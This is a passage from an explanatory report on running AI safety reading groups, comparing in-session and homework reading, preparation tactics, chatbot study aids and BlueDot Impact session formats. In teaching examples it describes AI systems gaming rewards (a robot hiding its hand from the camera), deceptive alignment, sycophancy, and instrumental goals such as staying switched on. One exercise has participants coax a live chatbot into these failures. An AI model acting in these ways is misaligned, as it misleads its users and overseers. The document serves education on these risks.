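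With two texts instead of three, the slowest reader finishes in 60 minutes even on the less favourable assumption, which leaves an hour of a two-hour meeting. Most campus groups advertise this split. Their "hour of reading" therefore means about 40 minutes of text at a fast reader's speed. A slow reader might need almost three hours for the second week of Ngo's early 2022 curriculum, so a group can't simply use a homework syllabus for reading during the session.

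Programmes with homework usually ask for more time overall, which makes them hard to compare with the others. MIT AI Alignment asks for two hours a week in total. Several online programmes have asked for three and a half hours a week, including a 2023 programme aimed partly at philosophers (*Announcing Key Phenomena in AI Risk*). AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* asked for three and a half hours per unit, on five consecutive days. BlueDot asks for five hours.

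In summer 2025, AISST offered both formats, each taking about two hours in total. In-person cohorts met for two hours and read during the meeting. According to *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, online cohorts met for one hour after about an hour of reading at home. The table compares this online version with three other programmes, including one from the Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024).

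| Programme | Reading each week | Discussion each week | Total each week | Reading over the whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown AI Safety Team, technical | About 1 hour, in session | About 1 hour | 2 hours | About 8 hours in 8 weeks |
| *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, technical, online | About 1 hour, at home | 1 hour | 2 hours | About 8 hours in 8 weeks |
| *Announcing Key Phenomena in AI Risk* | At least 2 hours, at home | 1.5 hours | 3.5 hours | At least 14 hours in 7 weeks |
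| BlueDot Impact, technical | 2 to 3 hours, at home, including writing | 2 hours | 5 hours | 12 to 18 hours in 6 weeks |

If participants spend two hours a week in total, assigning the reading as homework does not, in theory, give them more reading or discussion than doing it in the session. The larger programmes cover more because they ask for more time. The main question for an organiser is whether participants will put in the extra hours.

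A rough calculation can assume that each person does either all of the reading or none of it. Two hours of homework then produce more reading on average than one hour in session only if more than half of the cohort does it. If one in three people do the homework, as Cressman suggests, the average is 40 minutes per person. If four in five do, it is 96 minutes.

Even if each of six people has an 80% chance of having done the reading, independently of the others, all six will have done it in only about a quarter of sessions. In the rest, the facilitator has to explain the text to somebody or leave somebody out. When the group reads during the session, everyone has at least had the text in front of them.

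### Depth, and people who read slowly

Homework suits long arguments because a reader at home can go back to the beginning, follow a link to a paper that the author is criticising, or leave a difficult section until the next day. The effective altruism organiser valued what the pilot report called "clicking journeys" from one article to another. None of this is practical in a 20-minute slot, and a syllabus of only short texts may make the arguments seem simpler to newcomers than they are. Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, for instance, breaks its case into a series of premises, and a reader who sees only two sections can't judge how well the premises fit together.

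A newcomer who reads at home may also get stuck with nobody to ask. Someone who misunderstands what a reward model is on the first page of a text on RLHF may get little from the other nine pages. In a session, that person can ask the facilitator and resume reading two minutes later. This is the best argument for reading technical material together, though it applies less to a cohort that already knows machine learning. The benefit depends on people being willing to interrupt a silent room. A facilitator can make that easier by sitting near the people most likely to need help, or by asking after the first page whether anything is unclear.

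Programmes that promise "no homework" often don't count background study. Brown's programme covers machine learning in an optional session zero, which people study in their own time if they need it. MAIA also lists its machine learning introduction as self-paced. The participants who know least may therefore have several hours of homework before the programme starts.

The two formats affect slow readers differently. At home, someone who needs 90 minutes for an hour's reading spends an extra half hour, and nobody else notices. In session, either the whole cohort waits or the slow reader joins the discussion without having finished, and everyone can see who is behind.

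Having enough time to read matters particularly for people with dyslexia. *The effect of audio-support on strategy, time, and performance on reading comprehension*, a small study of secondary school students, found that students with dyslexia spent longer on the texts than other students, with no significant difference in how well the two groups understood them. If that holds for university students, starting the discussion too early might deprive some members of the time they need to keep up. Audio is not an easy solution, since students in the study took longer with it than without it and understood no more.

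People who read English as a second language may face the same difficulty. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub requires a good level of English and assigns two to three hours of material a week, which participants study in their own time before or after a two-and-a-half-hour meeting. At home they can look up words or use a translation tool without delaying the group.

The simplest remedy is to send out the texts several days early and make advance reading optional. Brown's technical programme and AI Safety UCI both tell participants that they are welcome to read beforehand. The organiser has no extra work to do. Telling everyone is better than privately suggesting it to whoever finished last, and it lets people who need more time take it without explaining why. However, some of those people will have homework again, and they may be just as busy as the others.

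### Printed copies and screens

The organisers polled in 2024 were fairly confident that printed texts work better than laptops or phones. People can write on paper and are less likely to get distracted by their email. The Harvard group printed most of its texts from the beginning, though only some members preferred paper.

In the effective altruism pilot, the printed copies were expensive, heavy and inconvenient. The organiser concluded that they should have asked people to bring laptops and printed one to three copies for those who couldn't. Phones were a poor substitute because graphs were too small and messages were too distracting. The organiser also recommended keeping the texts in a numbered ring binder rather than a bound book, so that a group can replace individual readings when the syllabus changes.

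The cost of printing depends mostly on the length of the syllabus. Six people reading two ten-page texts a week would need 120 printed pages a week, or 960 over eight weeks. A group that already buys dinner can probably afford that, but it might not be able to afford 300 pages for each person. The group should also offer a digital copy to anyone who needs larger type, a screen reader or a translation.

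### Reading together online

When the Harvard and MIT organisers published their version, they said they did not know whether it would work online. In summer 2025, AISST kept reading in session for people who met in person but set homework for those who didn't, which suggests some doubt. Reading at home is a more natural choice online, where there is no dinner or shared room to make the silence pleasant, people can't see each other's screens, and an hour on a muted call may feel like a waste.

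However, MAIA's summer 2026 cohorts met over Zoom with dedicated reading time, according to *MAIA AI Safety Fundamentals Fellowship Application (Summer '26)*, an announcement reposted by Pierre Bedell (2026). Each cohort had around six people and one facilitator, compared with about ten people and two facilitators in person during the year. The smaller size should reduce waiting, because a group of six is less likely than a group of ten to include a very slow reader. MAIA has not published results showing whether people read as carefully on a call as in its office.

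Groups that read during the session could ask participants to leave comments in a shared document as they read. A journal club at UCLA did this in early 2025, with some members in the room and others on Zoom. Participants found the 15 to 20 minutes of silence slightly awkward at first, but *Streamlining Academic Reading Groups* describes it as one of the best parts of the format. The comments also gave the moderator a starting point for the discussion. However, the club was for students and researchers interested in moral psychology, and it met for only five weeks.

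### Mixing the two

Groups can mix the two formats. Central Michigan University (2026) suggests that lecturers set reading as usual and then spend the first 10 to 15 minutes of class on it, so that students who didn't finish can catch up. In an alignment cohort, those who have already read the text could use the time to reread the hardest page or write down an objection. Participants may come to rely on the catch-up time, though, and stop reading at home. Fifteen minutes is enough to catch up on a 20-minute text but not on two hours of material.

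Each week at the UCLA club, a different member read a paper, wrote a summary of two or three pages and led the discussion. The others read only the summary, in silence, at the start of a one-hour meeting. Members could use ChatGPT for a first draft, but had to read the paper themselves and edit the result. This format lets a group cover a whole paper in an hour, but everyone depends on one person's reading, and a newcomer to alignment may well misunderstand the paper in ways nobody else can detect. The format seems better suited to people who have finished an introductory programme, or to a week when the facilitator writes the summary.

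Some groups read aloud during the session. *Why you should try a live reading session* describes eight months of sessions in which friends and colleagues took turns reading a text aloud, with regular stops for discussion and no homework. Everyone finishes each paragraph together, so nobody has to wait for others to catch up. But most adults read faster silently than aloud, and people with dyslexia or limited English might hate taking a turn. A facilitator could read one difficult paragraph aloud and leave the rest for silent reading.

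A retreat allows more time for both reading and discussion. Ninell and Karan, who ran a reading group in Berkeley in summer 2022, took members away for two days. Each day, members had hours instead of minutes to read a week of Ngo's curriculum, which they discussed that afternoon.

A sensible arrangement for a first technical programme on campus would be to read two short, difficult texts during each two-hour session and send them out a few days early for anyone who wants a head start. Easier background material, such as an overview of recent AI progress, can be optional reading at home, kept to about 20 minutes, the length that worked in Boston. After two or three weeks the facilitator will know who is doing the optional reading. If nearly everyone is, the cohort could try reading one of the core texts at home too, which would free about half an hour for discussion.

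## How can a group get people to arrive prepared?

Homework gives a cohort more time to talk only if people do it. The easiest way to make that more likely is to tell applicants how much work to expect. BlueDot Impact discourages people from applying if they can't spare at least five hours a week. This presumably deters some people who would have fallen behind, but students who have enough time when they apply may have less later in the term.

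Organisers also have to find out who is doing the work. At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact did not know whether participants were finishing the resources before each session, because its courses ran on a static web page with no tracking. In the 2021 programme's final survey, participants reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week on it. Subtracting the 90-minute discussion leaves 3.3 hours, well over the two hours of reading that the organisers had set. But only about half of those accepted into the programme filled in the survey, and a few enthusiasts, such as one participant who spent 85 hours in total and summarised every text, may have raised the average.

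### Exercises that the session needs

A written exercise should make people read more carefully, because they have to use what they read. In the 2021 programme, the exercises were mostly long questions to consider during or after the reading. Facilitators didn't ask about the answers, so many participants felt no need to write any, and only a minority found the exercises very helpful. Participants rated the exercises 5.7 out of 10, the lowest score for any part of the programme, compared with 7.5 for the readings.

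BlueDot's later courses base each session's activities on readings and exercises that people have done alone. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that the resources, exercises and activities were "on the whole very well liked". People on the next course told BlueDot in interviews that having to write something down clarified their thoughts. But everyone interviewed had completed the main part of the course, because the dropouts BlueDot invited didn't reply. The courses also differed from the 2021 programme in many other ways, so the better reception may have had little to do with linking exercises to sessions.

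A facilitator can easily link the preparation to the discussion. Before a week on RLHF, for example, they could ask each person to bring one question for which human raters would probably prefer a wrong answer. The session would open with those questions, so anyone who hadn't written one would have nothing to contribute. The exercise should be short. A BlueDot Impact facilitator who has run biosecurity cohorts counts people as prepared if they have read the main resources and spent 15 to 30 minutes on the exercises.

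Preparation can confuse people when no discussion follows it. BlueDot Impact used to assign an introductory week on machine learning, with exercises but no discussion session of its own. People confused it with the icebreaker meeting held the same week, and BlueDot dropped it for the June 2024 course.

### Giving each person a different topic

It is harder to leave the talking to others when each person has prepared a different topic than when everyone has read the same text. BlueDot Impact's alignment course used an exercise called teach-swap-explain, in which two people teach each other different material and each then explains the other's to the group. Most of the people BlueDot interviewed named this or the debates over agree/disagree statements as their favourite activity, and some said that teach-swap-explain made everyone prepare properly. One person disliked it because others in the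 cohort hadn't researched their case studies in much depth, or had picked the same one without checking.

The biosecurity facilitator avoids duplicates by having people divide up the options at the end of the previous session. Two days before the next session, participants get a reminder to tell the group which option they chose.

Dividing topics makes a cohort more dependent on each member. If six people each take a different topic and each has an independent 80% chance of preparing it, the group will usually miss at least one. With three topics and two people on each, it will cover all of them 88% of the time. Two people with the same topic can't teach each other, but each can pair up with someone who has a different one.

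Dividing extra material, such as case studies, among members is safer than dividing the core readings. If each person reads only one core text, they depend on other newcomers' summaries for the rest.

### Reminders and partners

A reminder helps people who forgot, but not people who have no time. The BlueDot facilitator therefore also uses the two-day reminder to ask anyone who can't prepare to move to another session. The best timing seems to depend partly on personal preference. One person in the 2024 interviews would have found a reminder one day ahead more useful than one three days ahead. If the preparation takes two or three hours, one day's notice leaves only one evening, which may already be full. If the text takes 20 minutes to read, a message on the morning of the session might work better. None of the groups discussed here has published a comparison of preparation with and without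 reminders, though an organiser with several cohorts could easily run one.

Lens Academy, a free online programme about the risks of misaligned superintelligence, gives each participant an accountability partner. The partners check in every week to make sure both have done the reading. One participant wrote in *Reflections on Lens Academy* that they had expected this to be a minor detail, but knowing someone else was waiting made it much easier to keep up. This is one person's experience of a six-week programme, but it fits with the 2024 interviews, in which people said they did the reading partly out of commitment to their cohort or to BlueDot's staff.

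Partners are less reliable in a programme that loses many people. If half of the participants drop out at random, half of those who stay will lose their partner. The organiser would need to form new pairs after the first few weeks, or start with groups of three. It would also help if partners sent each other a question about the text, because someone who hasn't read it can easily reply "yes" to "have you read it?"

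### Recall before review

Lens Academy also tells people what to do after they read. According to *Reflections on Lens Academy*, participants first spend a few minutes writing down everything they can remember of a chapter, without looking back. They then answer questions about what confused them, which claims they doubted and what assumptions they noticed. After that, they get questions that test their understanding, many of which ask them to explain their reasoning or evaluate an argument.

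Psychologists call the first step retrieval practice, and it usually helps people remember a text for longer than rereading does. The participant also began to read differently, expecting to reconstruct the argument later. The questions about doubts matter too, because the course is built around one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for one side.

Trying to recall a reading could expose gaps in understanding that a reader would otherwise miss. When BlueDot Impact asked interviewees to explain RLHF about eight weeks after studying it, most had the general idea, but few could say in detail how people's feedback gets into the model. Someone who tries to write out those steps straight after reading will notice the gap while the text is still open. A campus group can do this with a blank sheet of paper. It is unknown whether this would improve discussions, because the Lens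 Academy account has no comparison group and its writer used all of the programme's features together.

### Quizzes, grades and certificates

Lecturers can make reading count towards a grade. In Clump and Doll's study, master's students read more before a test than before class, though this may be partly because the test came later and they had more time.

Compulsory questions don't guarantee that people do the reading, however. The Illinois physics students had to answer them, and most still didn't read the textbook. People can get the answers from a friend or a chatbot instead. This is harder when the questions are about details that a summary would leave out, such as which objection an author concedes.

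An alignment cohort can apply very little of this pressure, because the facilitator has no grades to give and anyone who feels examined can leave. A quiz could still help people discover what they have misunderstood. Team-based learning, which medical students in Sydney rated well for participation, normally begins with a short test that students take alone and then again as a team. A cohort could do the same with three ungraded questions and discuss the ones people disagree on. This would probably improve the conversation, but without a grade it might not get anyone to read beforehand.

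Certificates are the nearest substitute for grades. The Centre for Effective Altruism awards one to people who attend at least six of eight discussions and submit an exit survey, so a participant can earn it without reading anything. An organiser could also require written exercises. People who want the certificate would then have a reason to do the exercises, but they might also be tempted to have a chatbot write them, and checking who wrote an exercise is much harder than checking attendance.

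### Chatbots as reading help

Most of the people BlueDot Impact interviewed in 2024 used AI to explain difficult technical ideas, usually by uploading a paper and asking for simpler language. The chatbot sometimes made things up, particularly if they hadn't uploaded the paper, and they only realised this in the session. Newer models probably do this less, but people who need an explanation will struggle to notice when it is wrong, which is a good reason to discuss it with others.

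Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether chatbots help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let only a randomly chosen group use AI, then tested everyone without it. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The test had only five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question per student. On another unaided test a week later, the AI group still scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%.

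Most of the AI users worked with it as a tutor, mainly asking it to explain concepts. Their advantage lasted, but it faded for those who had AI write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways. Only 9% of the users relied on it purely to do the work, or about seven people if half the students were in the AI group. The experiment also gave everyone the same amount of time, whereas at home the greater danger is that someone uses a chatbot to get through an hour's reading in ten minutes.

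Chatbots gave worse results when they replaced another way of studying. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) had pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools study two short history passages. Every pupil studied one passage with only a chatbot. For the other, some only took notes, while the rest also used the chatbot. The researchers tested them three days later and analysed the results of 344 pupils.

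| Group | Measure | Chatbot alone | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes alone | Comprehension, out of 12 | 4.00 | 4.89 |
| Notes alone | Facts remembered, out of 20 | 8.83 | 10.80 |
| Notes and chatbot | Comprehension, out of 12 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Notes and chatbot | Facts remembered, out of 20 | 8.95 | 9.68 |

Pupils who tried both the chatbot alone and notes alone still thought the chatbot was more helpful, and more of them preferred it (42%, against 27% for notes). So participants' enthusiasm for a chatbot is poor evidence that they are learning from it. But Kreijkes and colleagues had no group that only read the passages, so their results can't show whether the chatbot was better or worse than no help. They also used GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than those available now, and passages of under 400 words. A newcomer stuck on a technical paper has more to gain from an explanation than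 a pupil reading a short passage.

AI help may also make people less willing to struggle with a text. In the third experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), some adults had access to GPT-5 while answering five reading comprehension questions and others did not. Everyone then answered three more without it. Among the 168 people analysed, those who had just lost the AI got 76% of the last three questions right and skipped 8%, while those who never had it got 89% right and skipped 1%. The researchers tested people immediately, so the effect may not last until a session several days later. Payment also didn't depend on correct answers, and reading group members may care more about the text than these participants did.

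In a larger experiment with fractions, Liu and colleagues found the drop mainly among people who said they had used the AI to get answers directly. These people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for those who never had AI. People again chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Summaries can be risky even for good readers. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood AI summaries less accurately than the original text, possibly because the summaries omitted important details. Talking to a chatbot for longer may not help either. *ReLay* (2026) compared interactive AI summaries with fixed ones written by people and found that neither the number nor the length of the messages that 50 participants sent predicted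 how much their comprehension improved.

People may not need to do the writing themselves. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) compared several ways of annotating a text, from AI-written notes to notes that readers typed themselves, and found that readers did not understand the text better when they were more involved in the annotation.

A facilitator could suggest that people read the text, write a few lines about it from memory, and only then upload it to a chatbot and ask about whatever they missed or found unclear. They could bring the chatbot explanation they trust least to the session. None of these experiments tested this routine, but it avoids the uses of AI that had the worst results.

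### When people arrive unprepared anyway

The group at the University of Buenos Aires splits up at the start of each session. People who completed the material go straight to open questions, while the others get a brief summary. The organisers began doing this because almost nobody did the exercises.

The BlueDot Impact facilitator used to let unprepared people listen in silence, but they still disrupted the session and often turned up unprepared again. The facilitator now asks near the start whether anyone hasn't managed to prepare, kindly asks those people to reschedule, and invites them to explain what got in the way.

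Rescheduling unprepared people protects the discussion for those who did the work, but it requires another session for them to attend. BlueDot runs many cohorts at different times, but on a campus with only one, a rescheduled person misses the week and may return even further behind. Rescheduling can also leave an awkwardly small group. If each of six people has a 60% chance of being prepared, three or fewer will remain almost half the time.

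The policy also depends on people admitting that they haven't done the reading, and the threat of being sent away gives them a reason to hide it. Most of the psychology students Dowling tested had misreported their reading even without that threat. People who do switch cohorts may find it harder to join in. Some of the BlueDot Impact interviewees felt less connected to their new cohort and were more hesitant to offer answers.

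In Buenos Aires everyone stays, which is better for attendance. But the split lets everyone see who hasn't done the reading, and people who get the summary every week may start to feel like lesser members. In 2021, some participants gave feeling less knowledgeable than others as one reason they were uncomfortable in discussions. A good summary also makes it easier to skip the reading next time. The format suits a large meeting with two facilitators better than a cohort of six, where the second group might be one person. Neither the Buenos Aires organiser nor the BlueDot facilitator gives figures for attendance or preparation before and after the change.

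A small campus group should usually keep unprepared people in the room. They can read the most important page while the others write down questions, and then join the discussion. If someone is unprepared several weeks in a row, the facilitator should ask them about it privately. The reading is probably too long if half the cohort is unprepared.

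## What do structured prompts and exercises add to open discussion?

In an open discussion, the facilitator asks what people thought of the reading and lets them take the conversation wherever they like. This takes no preparation and sometimes works very well. But the most talkative people take up most of the discussion time, and in a large cohort they may also sway the others, as they did in the groups of ten that Fay and colleagues studied.

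People can also hide their confusion, often without realising they are confused. Some participants BlueDot Impact interviewed in 2024 didn't realise until they had to discuss the material that they had understood less of it than they thought. In an open discussion, someone who has misunderstood the text can go unnoticed for an hour by agreeing with whoever spoke last.

Structure can also keep a conversation from drifting, though it doesn't always. A BlueDot co-founder who posts as jamie b found open discussion sometimes less valuable, and preferred to use a few specific prompts or help people reach a conclusion on some question. In a comment on EA UCI's *1 Question, 90 Minutes*, another organiser described research-based meetings where people tended to debate abstract or shallow topics instead of getting into the details. That organiser suspected that one cause might have been too much control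 over how people did the research.

### What makes a prompt useful

People can answer a vague prompt without having read anything, but a useful one makes them return to the text and decide something. The first two prompts in this table come from published session plans, and the third follows a pattern that BlueDot Impact has used.

| Original prompt | A more useful version |
|---|---|
| "What do you think? Debate and discuss!" | An AI agent books travel for a large company. Which of the intermediate goals in Bostrom's paper would help it do that job? What would it have to be capable of before you worried? |
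| How should we balance checks on AI companies against their trade secrets? | Companies should have to let outside evaluators inspect a model's internals, even if some trade secrets leak. Agree or disagree? |
| Why might RLHF be insufficient for safety? | Raters keep choosing flattering answers. You can change one step of RLHF. Which one, and how might the model still end up flattering people? |

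The first prompt is from *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, a student group's outline for an opening two-hour session. The prompt follows half an hour on Nick Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will" and a short video about faulty AI systems. Bostrom argues that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. If participants are asked what they think, one can call this silly and another frightening without either looking at the argument again. With the rewritten version, they have to remember which goals Bostrom lists and work out whether his reasoning applies to a fairly mundane machine.

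The second question comes from *Week 5*, a 90-minute plan for a session on testing AI models. A longer version appears in a table of statements for participants to vote on, but nobody can vote on a question that begins with "how". Another item in the table is the claim that current methods are sufficient to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. Nearly everyone who has done the reading will disagree, so the discussion will be short. "Evaluators will be able to detect deceptive alignment reliably within five years" would probably divide people more evenly.

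The third rewrite follows advice from Jones, who thought questions asking for solutions were more productive than those that only asked people to criticise an idea or say whether it was good, though Jones did not measure this. The second half of the rewritten question matters because newcomers tend to like their own solutions. With it, someone who suggests hiring expert raters still has to explain what happens if the experts also prefer flattering answers.

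Vague questions can help a group warm up. In an AI class at Clark University, groups of three to five spend about five minutes on what stood out in the readings, then move to a hypothetical question about how we should treat a computer that passed the Turing test. The first question has no wrong answers, and the responses show what people want to talk about.

A facilitator can also have people write before they speak. The plan in *AI discussion slideshow* gives them four minutes to privately write down one compelling reason a statement might be true and one reason it might be false. This gives people with no opinion something to say and makes people with a strong opinion consider the other side.

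### A 110-minute session, step by step

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, written for the March 2024 alignment course, schedules every session to the minute. Each cohort meets on a video call and types into a shared document with space for up to eight names. The second session, "What is AI safety?", runs as follows.

| Minutes | Activity | Planned steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Open questions | 5 minutes writing, 2 reading each other's questions, 8 in the whole group |
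| 15–50 | Votes on common arguments | 5 minutes voting, 10 in pairs, 15 in the whole group, 3 writing a takeaway |
| 50–55 | Break | 5 minutes away from the screen |
| 55–95 | Misalignment case studies | 2 minutes of instructions, 7 teaching a partner, 7 with roles swapped, 21 in the whole group |
| 95–110 | Wrap-up | 5 minutes writing takeaways and feedback, 5 in the whole group |

People start by writing down questions about the reading. One suggested prompt is whether they would feel comfortable explaining the alignment problem to a friend, and what they would struggle to get across. They then read and comment on each other's questions. Seven minutes into the session, the facilitator has a written list of what the cohort doesn't understand, including points from people who haven't yet spoken. Unanswered questions can become extra statements in the next activity.

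That activity is a think-pair-share, in which people write alone, then talk in pairs, then report to the whole group. Here they vote on the six statements instead of writing, and BlueDot encourages them to go with their gut. The statements include "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs" and "We won't hand over control to systems we don't understand". In pairs, people look for statements on which they voted differently and try to find the belief behind the difference. Two people who disagree about whether good AIs will protect us may have the same expectations of the technology. One may assume that the defenders will have more computers, while the other thinks that attacking is easier than defending however many computers each side has, which gives them a narrower question to argue about.

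The vote only works if people disagree about something. If any two people give the same answer to a statement 70% of the time, independently for each statement, 88% of pairs will differ on at least one of the six. If they agree 90% of the time, that falls to 47%, and about half of the pairs have no disagreement to discuss. Participants in BlueDot's trial cohorts agreed too often, so Jones tested different statements during the week, but still thought they could be more controversial. One of the original six predicted that AI capable of transforming the economy would arrive within 15 years. A facilitator using the template now could change that to three years.

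After the break, participants do a teach-swap-explain exercise. Before the session, each person has researched a case in which an AI system did something its designers didn't want. In one case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The teacher has seven minutes to explain a case, without notes, to a partner who has studied a different one. The partner asks questions until they can say from memory what the system should have done, what it did, and which type of misalignment this was. The robot is an example of outer misalignment, because people trained it for the wrong goal by rewarding what looked like a grasp. In inner misalignment, the training goal is right but the system learns a different one. For example, a system might learn to run to the corner of a maze where the prize had always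 been, and keep running there after somebody moved the prize.

The partners swap roles, and then everyone returns to the group. Each learner who is called on explains the case they were taught, and their teacher says whether the summary is accurate. This reveals gaps in the learner's understanding, since a learner who only half understood will soon get stuck. But it can't reveal the teacher's own mistakes. If the teacher mistakenly thinks the robot is a case of inner misalignment, the learner will repeat this and the teacher will confirm it, so the facilitator needs to know the cases well. There is only time for two to four learners to present, so in a cohort of eight at least half of the cases never reach the whole group.

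The written steps add up to 49 minutes of whole-group talk, 24 minutes in pairs and 20 minutes of silent reading, voting and writing. In a group of eight, the pair work gives each person about twice as much speaking time as the whole-group talk, in half the time. People coming back late from breakout rooms can easily use up the remaining ten minutes.

The plan assumes that participants have spent two or three hours preparing. A campus group that reads during the session and has an hour left to talk should choose one of the two main activities. It can also run a teach-swap-explain exercise without homework. Half the cohort spends ten minutes reading one short case while the other half reads another, and each person then pairs up with someone from the other half. The exercise takes about 40 minutes, including 14 minutes of teaching and 15 minutes of discussion.

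A shared document is less useful when everyone is in the same room. *I made an AI safety fellowship* describes an organiser who turned BlueDot's materials into slides and used them to guide the conversation, not to lecture. Paper also works in person. One person BlueDot interviewed had a disability that made it difficult to speak and type at the same time, and a facilitator could offer to take notes for anyone with the same difficulty.

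### What BlueDot does differently in 2026

BlueDot replaced the March 2024 template within months, and the document now recommends the June version. The June course added self-marked comprehension questions, which Jones says were well received. BlueDot's discussions now last two hours, ten minutes longer than the session above.

In 2024, participants wrote their questions in the first five minutes of the session. A facilitator's guide that BlueDot Impact published in August 2026 instead has them fill in sections before the session on what they learned and what they still want to ask. They then spend the first few minutes commenting on each other's entries. This leaves more time for talking, and the facilitator can see from an empty row who may not have prepared. But busy people may never write their questions, whereas five quiet minutes at the start give everyone a chance to do so.

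The guide still expects people to be able to explain a "deep dive" to a partner, although they will probably use their notes, which the 2024 template told them not to do. One unit of BlueDot Impact's current *Technical AI Safety* course suits this exercise because it offers a choice of four companies' approaches to safety testing, each with about an hour of work. Eight people could cover all four, with two people on each.

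The guide also limits long speeches. After one or two minutes, the facilitator raises a hand to signal that the speaker has two more sentences or 30 seconds, whichever is shorter. If the speaker continues, the facilitator summarises the point and calls on someone else. Participants learn the rule in the first session, so nobody should take it personally. The facilitator also writes an answer to every exercise beforehand, which makes it easier to challenge weak answers. These are the habits of one person who teaches biosecurity, and other BlueDot facilitators may work differently. A group starting now would do better to adapt BlueDot's current discussion documents than the 2024 template.

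### Role-playing a release in 24 hours

The first session of the March 2024 course includes a 45-minute role-play in which a secretive company called Agentia AI has built a system that can do many remote jobs at a fraction of the cost of human labour. In tests it usually, but not always, did what people wanted. The company will release it in 24 hours, and only the cohort and the company know this. Participants think alone for eight minutes about what to do, then have 12 minutes to agree on a plan.

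The facilitator then announces that world leaders took the cohort's warning seriously but couldn't act in time. In the scenario, North Korea has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) within hours of the release, and is threatening to cause serious harm with the model unless the United States helps expand North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. The leaders want advice, so people again write alone for five minutes before a 12-minute discussion.

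*Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), a participant's account of a later round, describes one cohort's response to a similar scenario. Somebody pointed out that North Korea only had to threaten to publish the weights. The cohort's proposals all centred on kill switches. Before the course, the participant had been comfortable leaving these problems to the large AI companies, but during the exercise they discovered "rather strong opinions" in favour of heavy-handed regulation.

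The exercise made that participant think, but the cohort's answer was poor. A company can't switch off a stolen copy of its model running on servers it doesn't control. A facilitator who noticed this could have asked who would press the switch and what it would be connected to. Otherwise, people might leave with a strong opinion based on a technical mistake.

Most participants in the March course found the role-play engaging, but some doubted that the scenario was realistic. BlueDot changed it and gave facilitators more guidance on answering questions about it. The script also overrides the cohort's decisions by telling the group that it alerted world leaders, even if it decided to contact the company or do nothing. A detailed story can make an outcome feel more likely than it is, even though each added detail makes it less likely. The facilitator could end by asking which step in the story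 people found least plausible.

Using a real country as the villain in the role-play also has a drawback. In the June 2024 course, some participants and a facilitator complained that discussions of AI governance centred on the United States or led people to assume that Russia was a bad actor. The role-play would work just as well with an unnamed government or a criminal group.

### Reproducing a failure on a live model

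In the third session, people try to make a real model misbehave. Each person picks one of ten problems associated with RLHF, such as repeating the user's opinions back to them, or refusing to say where to buy "coke" because the model confuses the drink with the drug. They spend seven minutes guessing the cause and deciding whether the problem is outer misalignment, inner misalignment or neither. They then explain their reasoning to one partner, discuss possible fixes with a second, and spend seven minutes trying to reproduce one of the problems with a chatbot. A ten-minute group discussion follows.

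In March 2024, BlueDot could reproduce eight of the ten problems with ChatGPT 3.5. The exceptions were removing a model's safeguards through further training and getting it to declare its love for the user. Models have changed since then, so a facilitator should try each problem the day before and drop most of those that no longer occur. One or two may be worth keeping, because the group can discuss whether the developers solved the underlying problem or only trained the model not to make that mistake.

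Seven minutes of trying out a chatbot can easily mislead people. If it praises someone's essay, it may be flattering them, or the essay may be good. A better test is to share the essay in two new conversations, with the person saying in one that they wrote it and are proud of it, and in the other that a stranger wrote it and it seems weak to them. If the chatbot's verdict changes, the person has seen flattery. They should repeat the test a few times, because chatbots can answer the same question differently.

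Language models make things up even before RLHF, because they have learned to produce plausible text, so reproducing this behavior doesn't show that RLHF causes it. A facilitator could add "what else might cause this?" to BlueDot's question about why RLHF might cause it.

In the 2024 interviews, people said that hands-on work was particularly engaging and helped them remember concepts. But these benefits depend on the tool being easy to use. In another session of the March course, people browsed features that researchers had found inside a model, and the interface confused some of them. The confusion mostly disappeared once BlueDot added more guidance and changed the order of the activities.

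### What participants liked, and where pairs failed

People in the 2024 interviews liked teach-swap-explain and the agree/disagree statements most. Both exercises take place partly in pairs. People liked the statements because they had time to think through a position and then argue it with someone who saw things differently. They also appreciated facilitators who gave them time to think.

Pairs worked less well on very technical points, when neither person knew the answer. In the whole group, the facilitator was often the only person who could clear up a confusion, but most pairs have to manage alone. To address this, the template's instructions for the sessions on RLHF and interpretability have the facilitator drop into different rooms and put people in a group of three if necessary. Pairing a beginner with someone more experienced would help too, if the cohort has enough experienced people.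 Otherwise, the facilitator can give pairs a short sample answer after five minutes to compare with their own.

A couple of people in the June course thought the sessions became repetitive towards the end because they kept reusing the same structures. Jones decided not to add variety for its own sake, since the complaint was rare and the structures seemed to teach the concepts very well. That seems reasonable, although people who got bored and left were probably less likely to complain. People also spend less time on instructions when they already know the format. A facilitator can vary the task without changing the structure, for example by having pairs rank four proposals instead of discussing one.

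In the March course, people in small cohorts wanted more whole-group discussion, while people in large ones wanted more time in breakout rooms. A cohort that shrinks from eight people to four during the term should therefore probably drop some of its pair work.

### What education research has found

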